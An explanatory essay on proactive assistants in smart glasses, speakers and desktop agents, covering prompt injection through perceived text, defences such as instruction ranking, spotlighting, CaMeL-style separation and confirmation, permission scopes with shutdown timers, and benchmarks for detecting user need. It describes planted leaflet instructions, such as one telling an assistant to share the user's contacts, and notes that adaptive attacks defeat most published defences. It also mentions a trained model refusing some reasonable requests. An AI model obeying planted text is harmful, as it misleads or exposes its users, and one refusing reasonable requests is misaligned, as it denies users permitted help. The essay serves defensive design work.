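Here $h_i$ is the representation of patch $i$ in the original image, $h_i^{\text{clean}}$ is its counterpart in the blurred image, and $\lambda_i$ depends on how far apart the two representations are. The aim is to weaken suspicious text without erasing it. Li and colleagues tested this only on wrong directions and only with two models. The attack success rate fell from 35% to 8% on one and from 4% to 0% on the other, the same as with the filter alone. The method also depends on the filter, because any text the filter misses appears in both images and leaves no difference to detect.

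### Limiting what a planted instruction can do

Developers can train a model to rank the sources of its instructions. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a method that places conflicting instructions in low-ranking parts of the input, such as web pages, and trains the model to answer as if those instructions weren't there. They also included harmless low-ranking instructions for the model to follow, so that it wouldn't learn to ignore every instruction from those sources. The trained model resisted some types of attack that weren't in its training data, though it also refused some reasonable requests.

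Training of this kind makes a model less likely to obey planted text but can't rule it out, and continuous sensing gives the text more chances to work. Suppose a model wrongly obeys a leaflet in 1% of the frames that contain it. If each frame were an independent trial, the chance of at least one failure in 100 frames would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Frames of the same leaflet are very similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it would probably still exceed 1%.

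Ranking sources is easier if the model knows where each input came from. An application can label each item as, say, the wearer's speech, an unknown voice, or text from the camera. Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that this method cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%. Photographs are harder to mark this way. Software can transcribe a leaflet and label the transcript, but a model that also receives the photo will read the leaflet directly.

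The assistant should also save these labels in its memory, so that each entry records who said or wrote something as well as what it was. If it summarises the evening and saves a line from the leaflet as something the user wants, then next week it will treat a stranger's instruction as the user's own preference. It could follow OpenAI's guidance on using memories sensibly and still be misled, because the error happened when it wrote the memory.

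A stronger approach separates the model that reads from the one that can act. Suppose the user says, "Put the class on this leaflet in my calendar." One model receives only that request and writes a short plan to get the title, date and time, then create an event. A second model reads the leaflet but has no tools and can only fill in those three fields. Ordinary code then carries out the plan. Instructions on the leaflet can't add a step because the model that wrote the plan never received them. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind and university researchers published in 2025, works roughly like this. It also tracks where each value came from, so it can block an email to an address taken from an untrusted page. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for a system without the protection.

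That seems an acceptable tradeoff for an agent that handles email or money. But a planted text can still supply a false date, and some tasks don't fit the design, such as "do everything on this to-do list", where the plan has to come from the text. Unrequested input is also difficult, because there is no request to base a plan on. For those inputs, the reading model could choose from a short list of responses that the user approved in advance, such as a reminder about a pan. The screen watcher NightWatch has a similar safeguard, a fixed list of questions.

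Confirmation is the last protection before the assistant spends money, sends a message or deletes something. A good confirmation request states the action, whom it affects and what prompted it: "The leaflet has a phone number for bookings. Shall I call it?" If the request leaves out the source, the user may assume the idea came from something they asked for earlier. OpenAI warns that asking about trivial steps can train people to approve everything automatically. The Echo in Portland failed in a different way, by taking background conversation as a "yes". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users define what the agents may do on their own. It also describes a separate check before the agents act, so the user isn't the only safeguard.

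We shouldn't have much confidence in any of these methods if they have been tested only against attackers who didn't know about them. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including spotlighting. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their defences need testing against more varied attacks. Separation is more promising than the other methods because it limits what the assistant can do even when an attack fools a model.

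Separation and confirmation still do little against the attacks that Li and colleagues studied, because all six aims of those attacks concern what the glasses tell the wearer. If the glasses wrongly tell a blind person that the path is flat, there is no action, such as a purchase or a message, to block or approve. It would help if the assistant checked text against the rest of the scene and said where its information came from, as in "There's a notice here about a flat path, but I can see steps."

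### Does any perceived instruction have authority?

Both companies' rules suggest a general principle: an assistant should never obey an instruction merely because it saw or heard one. The argument for it goes like this:

1. An instruction has authority over the assistant only if a principal issued it or delegated authority to whoever did.
2. Seeing or hearing an instruction shows that someone produced it, but not that a principal issued or endorsed it.
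3. An instruction can't establish its own authority, because anyone can write "this comes from your owner".
4. So perceiving an instruction never gives the assistant sufficient reason to obey it.

A user's spoken request has authority, even though a voice assistant hears it through the same microphone as everything else. The assistant needs evidence beyond the words to know whose request it is, such as the voice, a button press or the course of the conversation.

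The leaflet in (c) is an easy case for the argument. Its author isn't a principal and the user hasn't delegated anything, so the assistant should not follow any instructions in it. If the user asks what the leaflet is about, the assistant can summarise it and mention that part of it seems aimed at AI systems. If the user says "sign me up for this", the assistant may follow the printed steps for signing up, because the user has now delegated that task. It should still ignore any instruction to share the user's contact list.

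Now suppose the user arrives at a building and asks the glasses how to get in, and there is a "use other door" sign on the entrance. Whoever put it up has no authority over the assistant either, yet directing the user to the other door is obviously right. The sign is evidence. Suppose that 5% of such doors are out of use, and that a sign like this appears on 80% of those and on 1% of working doors. Then

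$$P(\text{out of use} \mid \text{sign}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.81$$

The sign raises the probability from 5% to 81%. If pranksters put such signs on 20% of working doors, the same calculation gives only 17%. Both results depend on how often the sign would be there if the door worked, not on its imperative wording. That frequency depends partly on how easily someone could fake the sign.

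Treating an instruction as evidence is different from obeying it, even when the assistant does what the sign asks in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to replace the instruction with the fact it suggests. If the assistant had learned that the door was locked by watching someone try the handle, it would still send the user to the other one. No comparable fact would make the user want to give their contacts to the leaflet's author. Better evidence can also outweigh the sign, so if people are walking in and out past it, the assistant should say so. But a false exit sign can fool an assistant that treats instructions as evidence, just as it can fool a person.

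If an assistant hears a public announcement telling everyone to evacuate, it should tell its user at once, especially if the user is deaf or wearing headphones, because the announcement is strong evidence of danger and the user would want to know. The building's staff may well have authority over the user, who ought to leave, but they have none over the assistant, and it doesn't need their orders to pass the message on. If the same announcement also asked every device to unlock its owner's front door or share its location, the assistant would need its own user's permission, or some other good reason, to do so. A quick check of the source would prevent a needless evacuation if the sound came from a film on the television.

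The premise about principals is hardest to apply when a bystander refuses something. Suppose the friend says to the glasses, "Please don't record this." On a strict reading, the friend has no authority, so the request only tells the assistant what the friend wants. The assistant may still stop, because it should give weight to the friend's interests and because a request for restraint needs less caution. If the user then says, "No, keep recording," that instruction could override the friend's request if the friend's wishes are one consideration among several. But if people have a right to veto the recording of their own confidences, it couldn't, and the premise about principals would need an exception. The veto seems the better rule for something as sensitive as a diagnosis, because the user can still remember the conversation without a recording, while the friend can't get the confidence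 back once a device has stored it.

### When several people share a device

A partner who says "add milk to the list" could be talking to the kitchen speaker or to the user. On Anthropic's view that roles depend on what someone does in the conversation, a partner who is talking to the speaker is a user, whoever owns the account. If the partner is talking to the user and the user's glasses overhear it, the partner isn't a principal of the glasses. The remark is still strong evidence that the household needs milk, so the glasses could offer to add it if the user seems to have forgotten, or add it without asking if the user has given standing permission.

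An assistant on a shared device can treat everyone who speaks to it as a user and still give them different powers. A sensible division would let anyone in the home do things that affect the household and are easy to undo, such as adding to the shopping list or pausing the music. Only the person concerned could spend their money, read their messages or send anything in their name. This would stop a controlling partner from using the kitchen speaker to find out where the other partner went that afternoon. Whoever set up the device shouldn't automatically be exempt from these limits, since that may be the controlling partner.

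Current documents are far from covering conflicts between people who share an assistant. Under OpenAI's rule for conflicting instructions, the later of two instructions with the same rank replaces the earlier one. That works well when one person changes their mind. But if one partner sets the heating to 19 degrees and the other then sets it to 21, the second setting replaces the first, and the device could switch back and forth all evening. It would be better for the assistant to mention the disagreement once so they can sort it out, for example by saying, "It was set to 19 a few minutes ago. Do you both want 21?"

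The device has to know who is speaking to apply any of these distinctions. A voice match is useful evidence, but a cold can prevent a match and a recording can fake one, so how confident the device needs to be should depend on the request. A weak match is enough for ordering milk. For a bank transfer, the device should ask for something a recording can't supply, such as approval on the account holder's phone. If it doesn't recognise the voice at all, it can treat the speaker as a guest, who can still use basic functions such as setting a timer.

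## What a user's standing permission covers

A user gives an assistant standing permission by agreeing in advance that it may do certain things without asking each time, for example by saying "you can put things on the shopping list when we run out". This differs slightly from a standing request, such as "tell me when the oven timer goes off", because the user has allowed the action without asking for it on any particular occasion.

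### What doesn't amount to permission

Consent to sensing doesn't by itself give an assistant permission to act on what it senses. A wearer who turns on super-sensing glasses agrees to photos every few seconds, but not to the assistant ordering washing-up liquid whenever a photo shows an empty bottle.

If a user has approved a milk order on each of the last four Fridays, the assistant can infer that they will very likely approve a fifth. But OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against treating a prediction of what the user might decide as a decision already made. KIberblick reports that the spec also tells models to keep what the user said separate from what the model inferred, and not to turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user says so.

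Even an assistant that predicts a user's decisions accurately will sometimes get them wrong. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), a field study of 131 Android users, describes a model that predicted their privacy decisions correctly 96.8% of the time. At that accuracy, an assistant making 20 such decisions a day would still get four or five wrong each week, and the user might never find out. When the assistant notices a pattern, it would do better to ask for standing permission: "You've bought milk four Fridays running. Should I order it every week?"

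The user's presumed interest is the hardest of these to set aside. A friend who noticed the forgotten pan would turn off the ring without permission, and nobody would complain. An assistant has less claim to do the same because it knows less about the situation and could repeat a bad guess in every home that uses the product. It can also usually ask first, but not when the user can't answer, which is why permission to call for help needs separate treatment.

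### Speaking and acting need separate permissions

Permission to remind the user about a pan on the hob doesn't include permission to turn the hob off, because the user can correct a mistaken reminder at once but may not notice a mistaken action for an hour. Speaking is sometimes riskier than acting, since the assistant can't take back a remark about a friend's diagnosis made in front of a colleague. A user could reasonably let an assistant adjust the lights without asking, because that is easy to undo, but forbid it to speak whenever there are guests.

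### The Model Spec's scope of autonomy

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the user and the assistant to share a clear "scope of autonomy" before the assistant acts independently. The scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data), and when it must pause for approval.

A product's design can set the scope of a standing permission, as when a programmer selects an option to apply code changes automatically. The assistant can also negotiate the scope with the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a plan that includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which the user had mentioned. The assistant waits for the user to agree before it books anything.

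OpenAI wants each scope recorded in a structured form so that software can check and enforce it. The record must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. Any agents it hands work to must stay within the same limits. The assistant may not leave the scope even when that seems to be in the user's best interest, but it can explain why a broader scope would help and ask for one.

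Under a related rule, the assistant should pursue goals only in ways that the instructions state or logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest how to approach the colleague but must not message them on its own.

Taken literally, "logically dictated" leaves little room for unrequested help, since "look after the kitchen" doesn't logically entail a remark about a pan. But under the same section, the model should also consider context and unstated preferences when it interprets an instruction. A workable reading is that the model can use context to clarify what the user meant, but not to add a new goal. If the user asks for eggs on the shopping list while a full carton is in view, the assistant can help by mentioning the carton, but leaving the eggs off the list would replace the request with its own conclusion.

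The 2026 revision puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should handle situations their instructions don't address while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists revised guidance on side effects among the changes. According to Mowshowitz, controlling side effects was a root rule and is now a default that users can explicitly override. The revision also says models shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

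### A scope record for the kitchen

OpenAI suggests five fields for a scope record. For an assistant that runs across the user's glasses, speaker and laptop, they might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | Speech through the glasses, messages on the laptop screen, shopping list, calendar, hob controls |
| `tool_constraints` | Calendar: read entries and move the user's own reminders, but send nothing to anyone else. Hob: turn a ring off only after two reminders, two minutes apart, get no answer. |
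| `max_cost` | Nothing without approval |
| `latest_time` | 31 January 2027, 23:59 |
| `additional_details` | Purpose: help the user keep track of cooking, shopping and appointments. Ask before deleting anything. Offers of any other help: one a day at most, on the laptop screen. |

In (d), the user leaves a pan on the heat. Cooking is within the stated purpose, so the assistant may say through the glasses that the ring is still on. If the user replies that the pan is meant to be there, the assistant should stop reminding them about this pan, but it shouldn't conclude that they never want such reminders. If the user doesn't answer two reminders, the assistant may turn off the ring and say that it has. This will occasionally ruin the food, so the user should know that before agreeing.

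In (f), a notice arrives that a meeting has moved. The assistant may tell the user once the call allows it, and may move the user's own reminder to match. If the new time clashes with a dentist's appointment, the assistant may point that out, but it may not decline the meeting, because declining would send something to another person. It also can't draft a reply, since email isn't one of its tools.

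The failing spreadsheet formula in (e) falls outside the stated purpose. The agent can see all three errors, but the record doesn't permit it to edit the sheet. OpenAI's advice to ask for a broader scope only partly helps, because asking is itself an unrequested interruption. The last line of the record deals with this by allowing one offer a day. If the user accepts, the agent may fix that formula, but it should ask again before changing others.

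Few people would write such a record themselves. The assistant would probably have to draft one for the user to correct, as in the London example, and many users would accept the draft unchanged. The manufacturer's defaults would then apply in most cases.

### VisionClaw, glasses that can act

Researchers have already given smart glasses many of the powers that such a record would have to limit. *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that streams audio and about one picture a second from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to Google's Gemini Live model. When the wearer asks for something that requires action, Gemini passes the task to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac or a rented server. OpenClaw can send email, browse the web, edit files and control devices. Gemini then tells the wearer the result aloud.

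In a laboratory study, 12 people used three systems: VisionClaw, the same glasses without an agent, and a phone agent without visual input. They made notes from a receipt, drafted an email based on a printed paper, looked up a book and perhaps added it to a shopping cart, and controlled a light bulb. VisionClaw was 13% to 37% faster, and participants rated the tasks 7% to 46% less difficult with it. In the direct comparisons, however, the time savings were statistically significant only against the glasses without an agent, on the email and light-bulb tasks.

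Participants succeeded in 85.4% of tasks with VisionClaw, 89.6% with the phone agent and 97.9% with the glasses alone, where they did the last steps themselves. With so few participants, those differences could be due to chance. VisionClaw's lowest success rate, 58% on the receipts, was mainly due to misreading small print. Such an error matters little in a note but would matter more in an expense claim filed by an agent.

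Four members of the research team also used the system in their daily lives in February and March 2026, making 555 spoken requests over 55 person-days. Each request led to 3.2 tool uses on average, and one led to 27, so a short sentence can set off many steps that the user never specifically approved. The four were comfortable delegating minor tasks, but they still checked the details of purchases and important emails on a screen. Without a screen, they often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed silently. One described giving commands as a "lottery". These were experts using their own system, so other people might trust it less, or trust it too much because they don't know how it fails.

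VisionClaw perceives continuously but almost always acts only after a spoken request. The one exception that Liu and colleagues mention is a warning about a duplicate item in a shopping cart, which resembles the remark about the eggs. They suggest that a proactive version could bring up the shopping list in a supermarket, offer a briefing before a meeting, find reviews of a product in the wearer's hand, or save important information in the background. They leave open how to keep such help welcome, and how it would affect people's decisions and sense of control over time. Saving information in the background would also need a different permission from the other suggestions, because the assistant would store something without telling the wearer.

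### Asking permission on the spot

An assistant could avoid relying on advance permission by asking each time. Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022) tested this in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*. They had 23 pairs of people hold conversations while a researcher, secretly playing the assistant, offered suggestions. As soon as the assistant heard something it could use, it asked for permission. The researchers tried several designs for these requests and then interviewed the participants.

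Most participants were excited about the assistant even though it listened continuously. They wanted control over what it did and over their data, but generally cared more about avoiding interruptions than about detailed control over what it heard. One session can't show how they would feel after a month of requests, though they seem unlikely to like them more. People may also put up with more interruptions when the requests involve money rather than the use of overheard speech.

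Newer work suggests asking only when a choice depends on the user's preferences. Morae, a 2025 research system that operates websites for blind and low-vision people, pauses at such choices. In its user study, people completed more tasks and got options that suited them better than with agents that didn't pause this way. Those users had already asked for help with a task, so a question about it was easier to justify than one prompted by an overheard remark.

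### Permissions that are too narrow or too broad

Narrow permissions produce many prompts. VisionClaw's users averaged 10.1 requests on each day they used it. Asking before every tool use would have meant about 32 prompts a day, not counting prompts for unrequested help. At that rate, users seem likely to start approving prompts automatically, as OpenAI warns.

Research on phones supports that concern. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions list when installing an app. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading them, but it does mean that a dangerous request would arrive among many harmless ones.

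Broad permissions avoid repeated requests for approval, but they also cover actions the user didn't have in mind. A user who says "keep the fridge stocked" is thinking of milk and eggs. The assistant might cancel a large delivery because the fridge is already full, not knowing that the food is for a party. In a sense the user agreed to this, but they don't find out that their permission covered it until the guests arrive.

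Broad permission seems the worse default for an ambient assistant, because its inputs are so varied that the user can't foresee most of the situations in which the permission would apply. But narrow permission protects the user only if the assistant's requests for further permission are rare enough that the user thinks about each one. For many small matters, it is therefore better for the assistant to do nothing than to ask.

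### Reversible actions first

One way to let an assistant do more without asking is to start with actions that are easy to undo. OpenAI prefers steps the assistant can reverse to steps the user would have to repair. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, for example, the assistant should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that models should balance reversibility against finishing the job quickly and effectively.

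The evidence that this works for ambient assistants is indirect. VisionClaw's users made much the same distinction when they delegated small tasks but checked purchases. But an action is only reversible in practice if the user finds out about it in time. Putting coffee back on a shopping list is easy, but if the assistant removed it without telling the user, they won't find out until they get home without it. So the assistant needs to report reversible actions briefly or record them in a log that the user actually reads.

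### Adjustable levels of initiative

Another proposal is to let the user choose how much initiative the assistant takes. For the pan, the levels, from lowest to highest, might be to answer only when asked, give a reminder, offer to turn off the ring, or turn it off and tell the user. The user could choose a high level for the shopping list and a low one for the hob. A single setting for everything would have the same problem as broad permissions.

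Research on automation in general supports taking care when an assistant moves from giving advice to acting. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when it failed, especially once the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

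People change the level of initiative they allow as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code let it act without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is reasonable for a programmer who can see the agent's output on a screen, but someone cooking in smart glasses that have no display can't supervise an agent that way. For that person, the assistant's level of initiative should probably rise more slowly, and only when they choose to raise it.

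### Permissions that expire

OpenAI's shutdown timer suits a task like booking a trip within a day. It suits a standing permission less well, because a short timer produces frequent renewal prompts, which people may also approve without reading. Android instead removes sensitive permissions from apps that the owner hasn't opened for a few months. That spares people from renewing the permissions they use, but a permission the assistant uses every day would never lapse.

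The case for having standing permissions expire rests more on reasoning than on tests with ambient assistants. VisionClaw's deployment shows why a permission can become outdated even while the user relies on it. In the first days, the four researchers mostly asked about the weather, the news and similar topics. Weeks later, the system could draw on their calendars, emails and notes, and one of them had imported years of Google and Facebook records. The same instruction, such as "Tell me anything useful about the people I meet", would have allowed far more at the end than at the start.

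A permission could lapse when the facts behind it change, as well as on a set date. KIberblick describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. A home assistant could likewise ask again when it gains access to a new account, when a software update lets it control the hob, or when someone else moves in.

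## Recognising that a person needs help

Standing permission determines what an assistant may do, but the assistant still has to work out when someone needs help. Suppose the user has agreed that the laptop agent may offer help with spreadsheets, and a formula then fails three times, as in kitchen input (e). The failures give the agent good reason to pay attention, but not yet to speak.

Research on proactive assistants often merges four different claims about such a moment:

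- An event occurred: something happened that the assistant could detect, such as an error message.
- Help was possible: the assistant could have done something to improve the outcome.
- Help was needed: without it, the person would probably have failed at what they were trying to do, or succeeded only with much more effort.
- Help would have been welcome: the person would have been glad to get it from this assistant at that moment.

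These can come apart in almost any combination, as different versions of the spreadsheet case show.

| What is going on at the laptop | Event | Possible | Needed | Welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has misspelt a function name and can't see the mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user is doing an exercise and wants to find the mistake alone | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| The user knows the fix but would happily skip the typing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
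| The user is entering bad values on purpose to test the sheet | Yes | No | No | No |
| The formula needs a file that only a colleague can open | Yes | No | Yes, from the colleague | No |
| The formula runs without errors but adds up the wrong column | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent receives the same three error messages in the first five cases, so it can't use them to distinguish between those cases. The wrong column may do the most damage, because nothing prompts the user to look for a mistake, and an agent that waits for errors will miss it too. Whether the user needs help with the exercise depends on their goal. Someone who wants a finished sheet does, but a ready-made answer defeats the purpose for someone who wants to learn.

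User studies have found some of the same gaps. *ProAgent* (2025) describes a trial with 20 people in which some of the systems offered help with subway adverts while the participants were busy with their phones and didn't need it. In a study reported in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a human operator played the assistant. When one participant muttered "whatever that means" while reading, the operator offered to explain, and the participant replied, "No, I don't need help." Most observers would probably have guessed the same as the operator.

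Help can also be correct and useful but unwelcome. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested a game support agent with ten players, four of whom complained that it interrupted them. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the explanations they had asked for. One player who valued the agent overall disliked getting feedback on every change before finishing it. According to earlier research reviewed in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), how welcome an intervention is depends on what the person is doing, who else is there and how much initiative they like an assistant to take.

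### Inferring need from movement, speech and screens

No sensor detects need directly, so current systems infer it from what a person does. The smart-glasses assistant *Pro²Assist* mostly relies on the person's place in a known procedure:

1. A motion sensor measures how fast the wearer's head is turning. The camera takes a pair of frames every second while the head is fairly still, and every half second when it turns quickly, because people tend to turn their heads when they look for something or move to another step.
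2. Software discards moments with little visible movement and describes the hand movements in words, such as "the left hand is moving down-right".
3. A vision-language model receives the picture, that description, a list of completed steps and written instructions for the task. It predicts which step the wearer is on, whether they have just started or are about to finish it, and whether they need guidance.
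4. Ordinary code blocks the message if the step and its status haven't changed since the last prediction.

The model relies largely on the written instructions to predict what help a person needs. If a recipe says to steep the tea after putting the bag in the mug, the model can make a good prediction of what a wearer holding the mug will need to know next. But the method assumes that people need guidance at certain points in a procedure, and whether they do depends on how well they know it. Of 20 people who tried the system, 90% found it useful, and 60% had never done their assigned task before. The help seemed somewhat lengthy or excessive to 20%, most of whom had done the task before. They agreed that the timing and content were appropriate, but one said that it "still feels intrusive to read through each time".

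An assistant can avoid some of this by speaking only when something seems to be going wrong. *ProcAgent* (2026) presents a system that silently records each valid step and intervenes only when it detects a likely departure from the procedure. If what the camera shows conflicts with the expected order, the user has the final say. This approach seems better for experienced cooks, but it wouldn't help a beginner who is standing at the counter with no idea what to do next, because they haven't made a mistake.

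Gaze could show whether that beginner keeps looking back at the recipe. *Pro²Assist* uses head movement as a rough substitute and lists eye tracking as a future addition. Speech can reveal more than either, but the participant who muttered "whatever that means" shows how easily an assistant can misread it.

On a computer, an agent can find different clues in the screen history, such as someone repeating the same operation, switching between a document and a search page, or pasting an error message into a chatbot. It usually has no written procedure to compare these actions with, so it also has to guess the person's goal.

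### Learning silence from human instructors

A model can learn when to speak by copying people who are good at it. *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026) uses HoloAssist, a collection of recordings of human instructors talking people through physical tasks. Software separated the background sounds from the voices and recreated the speech in clean synthetic voices. The model receives the video, the background sound and the learner's speech, but not the instructor's. Each second, it chooses "listen" or "speak", and if it chooses "speak", it also produces the words.

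Training started from MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters that can listen and speak at the same time, and had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce what the instructor did in each second of 60-second windows. Every window included at least one instruction surrounded by silence, so the model saw examples of both.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation, teaches a model to favour better attempts over worse ones. For each window, the fine-tuned model produced ten attempts, and software scored how closely their timing matched the instructor's. It paired the best attempt with one chosen at random from the worst three, provided that their scores differed by at least 0.10. For each pair, training then reduced the loss

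$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(a) - g(b)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{P_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the video and sound, $a$ is the better attempt, $b$ is the worse one, and $|y|$ is an attempt's length. The quantity $g(y)$ measures how much more likely an attempt has become than it was after fine-tuning, adjusted for its length. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse attempt to the better one. Despite the method's name, no learner expressed any of these preferences.

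Kim tested the models on 170 other sessions. A model's intervention counted as correct if it began at most 2.5 seconds before or 1.5 seconds after one of the instructor's. The scores are averages over sessions, so each F1 differs from the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 0.379 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| gpt-realtime-2 | 0.256 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
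| MiniCPM-o 4.5 before training | 0.259 | 0.108 | 0.113 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.467 | 0.235 | 0.274 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.482 | 0.285 | 0.324 |

The commercial models from Google and OpenAI did so badly mainly because their software waits for the user to speak, and people assembling things are mostly quiet, so their scores aren't evidence that the models can't recognise when someone needs help. Among the models that could speak unprompted, training clearly helped, but even the best one missed most of the moments when an instructor had stepped in, despite having the task's step-by-step recipe. Without it, the fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.274 to 0.240.

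A version with a higher $\beta$ reached an F1 of 0.345 but was probably a worse assistant. It spoke more often without saying anything meaningful, its precision fell to 0.401, and a language model rated its overall helpfulness lower. Human raters compared pairs of clips and preferred both trained versions to the original model (by about 45% to 32%, with the rest ties), but they had no clear preference between fine-tuning alone and the two stages together. The second stage's improvement in F1 may be too small for people to notice, or they may value the slightly more relevant wording that fine-tuning alone produced.

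### Learning silence from the user's reactions

An instructor's timing may suit most learners, but an assistant can't learn from it that a particular user hates help with spreadsheets. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop agent that tries to learn such preferences. It watches the screen continuously with a model that runs on the user's own hardware, so the raw screenshots can stay there. Before each decision about whether to offer help, the model writes down what has changed, what the user is probably trying to do, and its reasons for or against helping.

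Models seem to make better decisions when they write out their observations first. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted through its prompt had an F1 of 0.483 when it did this and 0.305 when it gave only a yes or no. Writing out observations gave better results in five of the six combinations of model and training method that the researchers compared.

They used the same order to label their test data. Real users' screen recordings would have exposed private information, so they took recordings of computer tasks from an existing collection and paired them with four invented users, ranging from one who wants a lot of automation to a "learning-oriented" one who wants help only when stuck. A larger model, Kimi-K2.6, first worked out what was happening on the screen and then decided whether that user would want support. The researchers kept a label only if two more runs agreed with it. People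 then reviewed the moments labelled as needing support, but not those where the label was to stay silent.

On this test, models given only instructions had F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.19, and adapting them to each user raised the best scores to between 0.35 and 0.48. With the 9-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the gain came from two of the four users. F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for the "eager hands-on" user and from 0.04 to 0.52 for the "automation first" user, but stayed at 0.39 for the learning-oriented one. False alarms rose from 5% to 25%. The agent had mostly learned to speak up for people who like help, which is easier than recognising when someone who usually prefers to work alone is stuck.

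In real use, Coco learns from whether the user engages with an offer or rejects it. An agent that learned only from these reactions could avoid every rejection by never offering anything, so Coco also looks back through its notes for signs that it should have spoken, such as the user repeating an operation or asking an AI for help soon afterwards. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these signs suggest, but don't confirm, that the user wanted help.

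Ten people used Coco for a week. A thumbs-up counted as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed need. F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Everyone used the adaptive version, so part of the rise could come from people getting used to the agent. The measure also misses times when someone wanted help but didn't ask, which makes the agent look better than it is.

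The rules Coco learned from one of the researchers show how reactions can help an assistant tell whether an event signals a need. By the second day, Coco treated a visible "TODO" as a sign that help would be useful. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" and stayed silent when they were only scrolling past one.

### Three benchmarks and their scores

EgoServe covers the widest range of help. Gong and colleagues built this benchmark to test EgoMemo, their assistant with a long memory. It has 3,437 instances in about 128 hours of first-person video of daily life, cooking and guided tasks. The instances fall into ten categories: safety alerts, tool suggestions, error recovery, resource reminders, next-step guidance, task reminders, memory recall, habit coaching, routine optimisation and links to earlier sessions. To score a hit, a system must choose the right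 category and respond during the labelled period or within a margin of 10 seconds for guided tasks, 25 for cooking and 60 for daily life.

Overall F1 was 8.0 out of 100 for EgoMemo, 4.7 for GPT-5-mini and about 3.5 for Qwen3-VL-Plus, but precision and recall varied widely by category.

| Category | Labelled instances | EgoMemo: precision / recall | GPT-5-mini: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
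| Safety alerts | 241 | 6.5% / 48.6% | 7.0% / 59.8% |
| Next-step guidance | 1,214 | 18.7% / 36.3% | 8.5% / 10.9% |
| Error recovery | 925 | 22.2% / 0.9% | 10.6% / 0.5% |
| Resource reminders | 127 | 2.5% / 33.9% | 2.7% / 59.8% |
| Average of all ten | | 9.4% / 17.8% | 5.3% / 14.8% |

GPT-5-mini caught more than half of the hazards, but for each safety alert that matched a label, it gave about 13 that didn't. In error recovery, the category most like the failing formula, EgoMemo found about eight of 925 cases (under 1%). Qwen3-VL-Plus, which had the lowest overall score, found 7.5%, so EgoMemo's memory gave it no advantage in noticing mistakes.

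For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of volunteers, mostly students, during more than 500 hours of real computer work. They divided the recordings into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI chatbot or coding assistant. The benchmark treats the moments when people turned to an AI as the ones when they needed help. A model has to distinguish these from similar moments when people didn't turn to an AI, usually using the previous five minutes of activity.

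With simple instructions, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. F1 scores make the other models look better than they are. Judging from the published scores, people had turned to an AI in about half of the test moments, so a program that always offered help would have an F1 of about 67%. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.1% by offering help in nearly every case. Asking a small Qwen model to reason step by step cut its recall from 94.4% to 17.1% and also lowered its accuracy. A model that can go from offering help almost constantly to almost never because of a change in the prompt can't reliably recognise who needs it.

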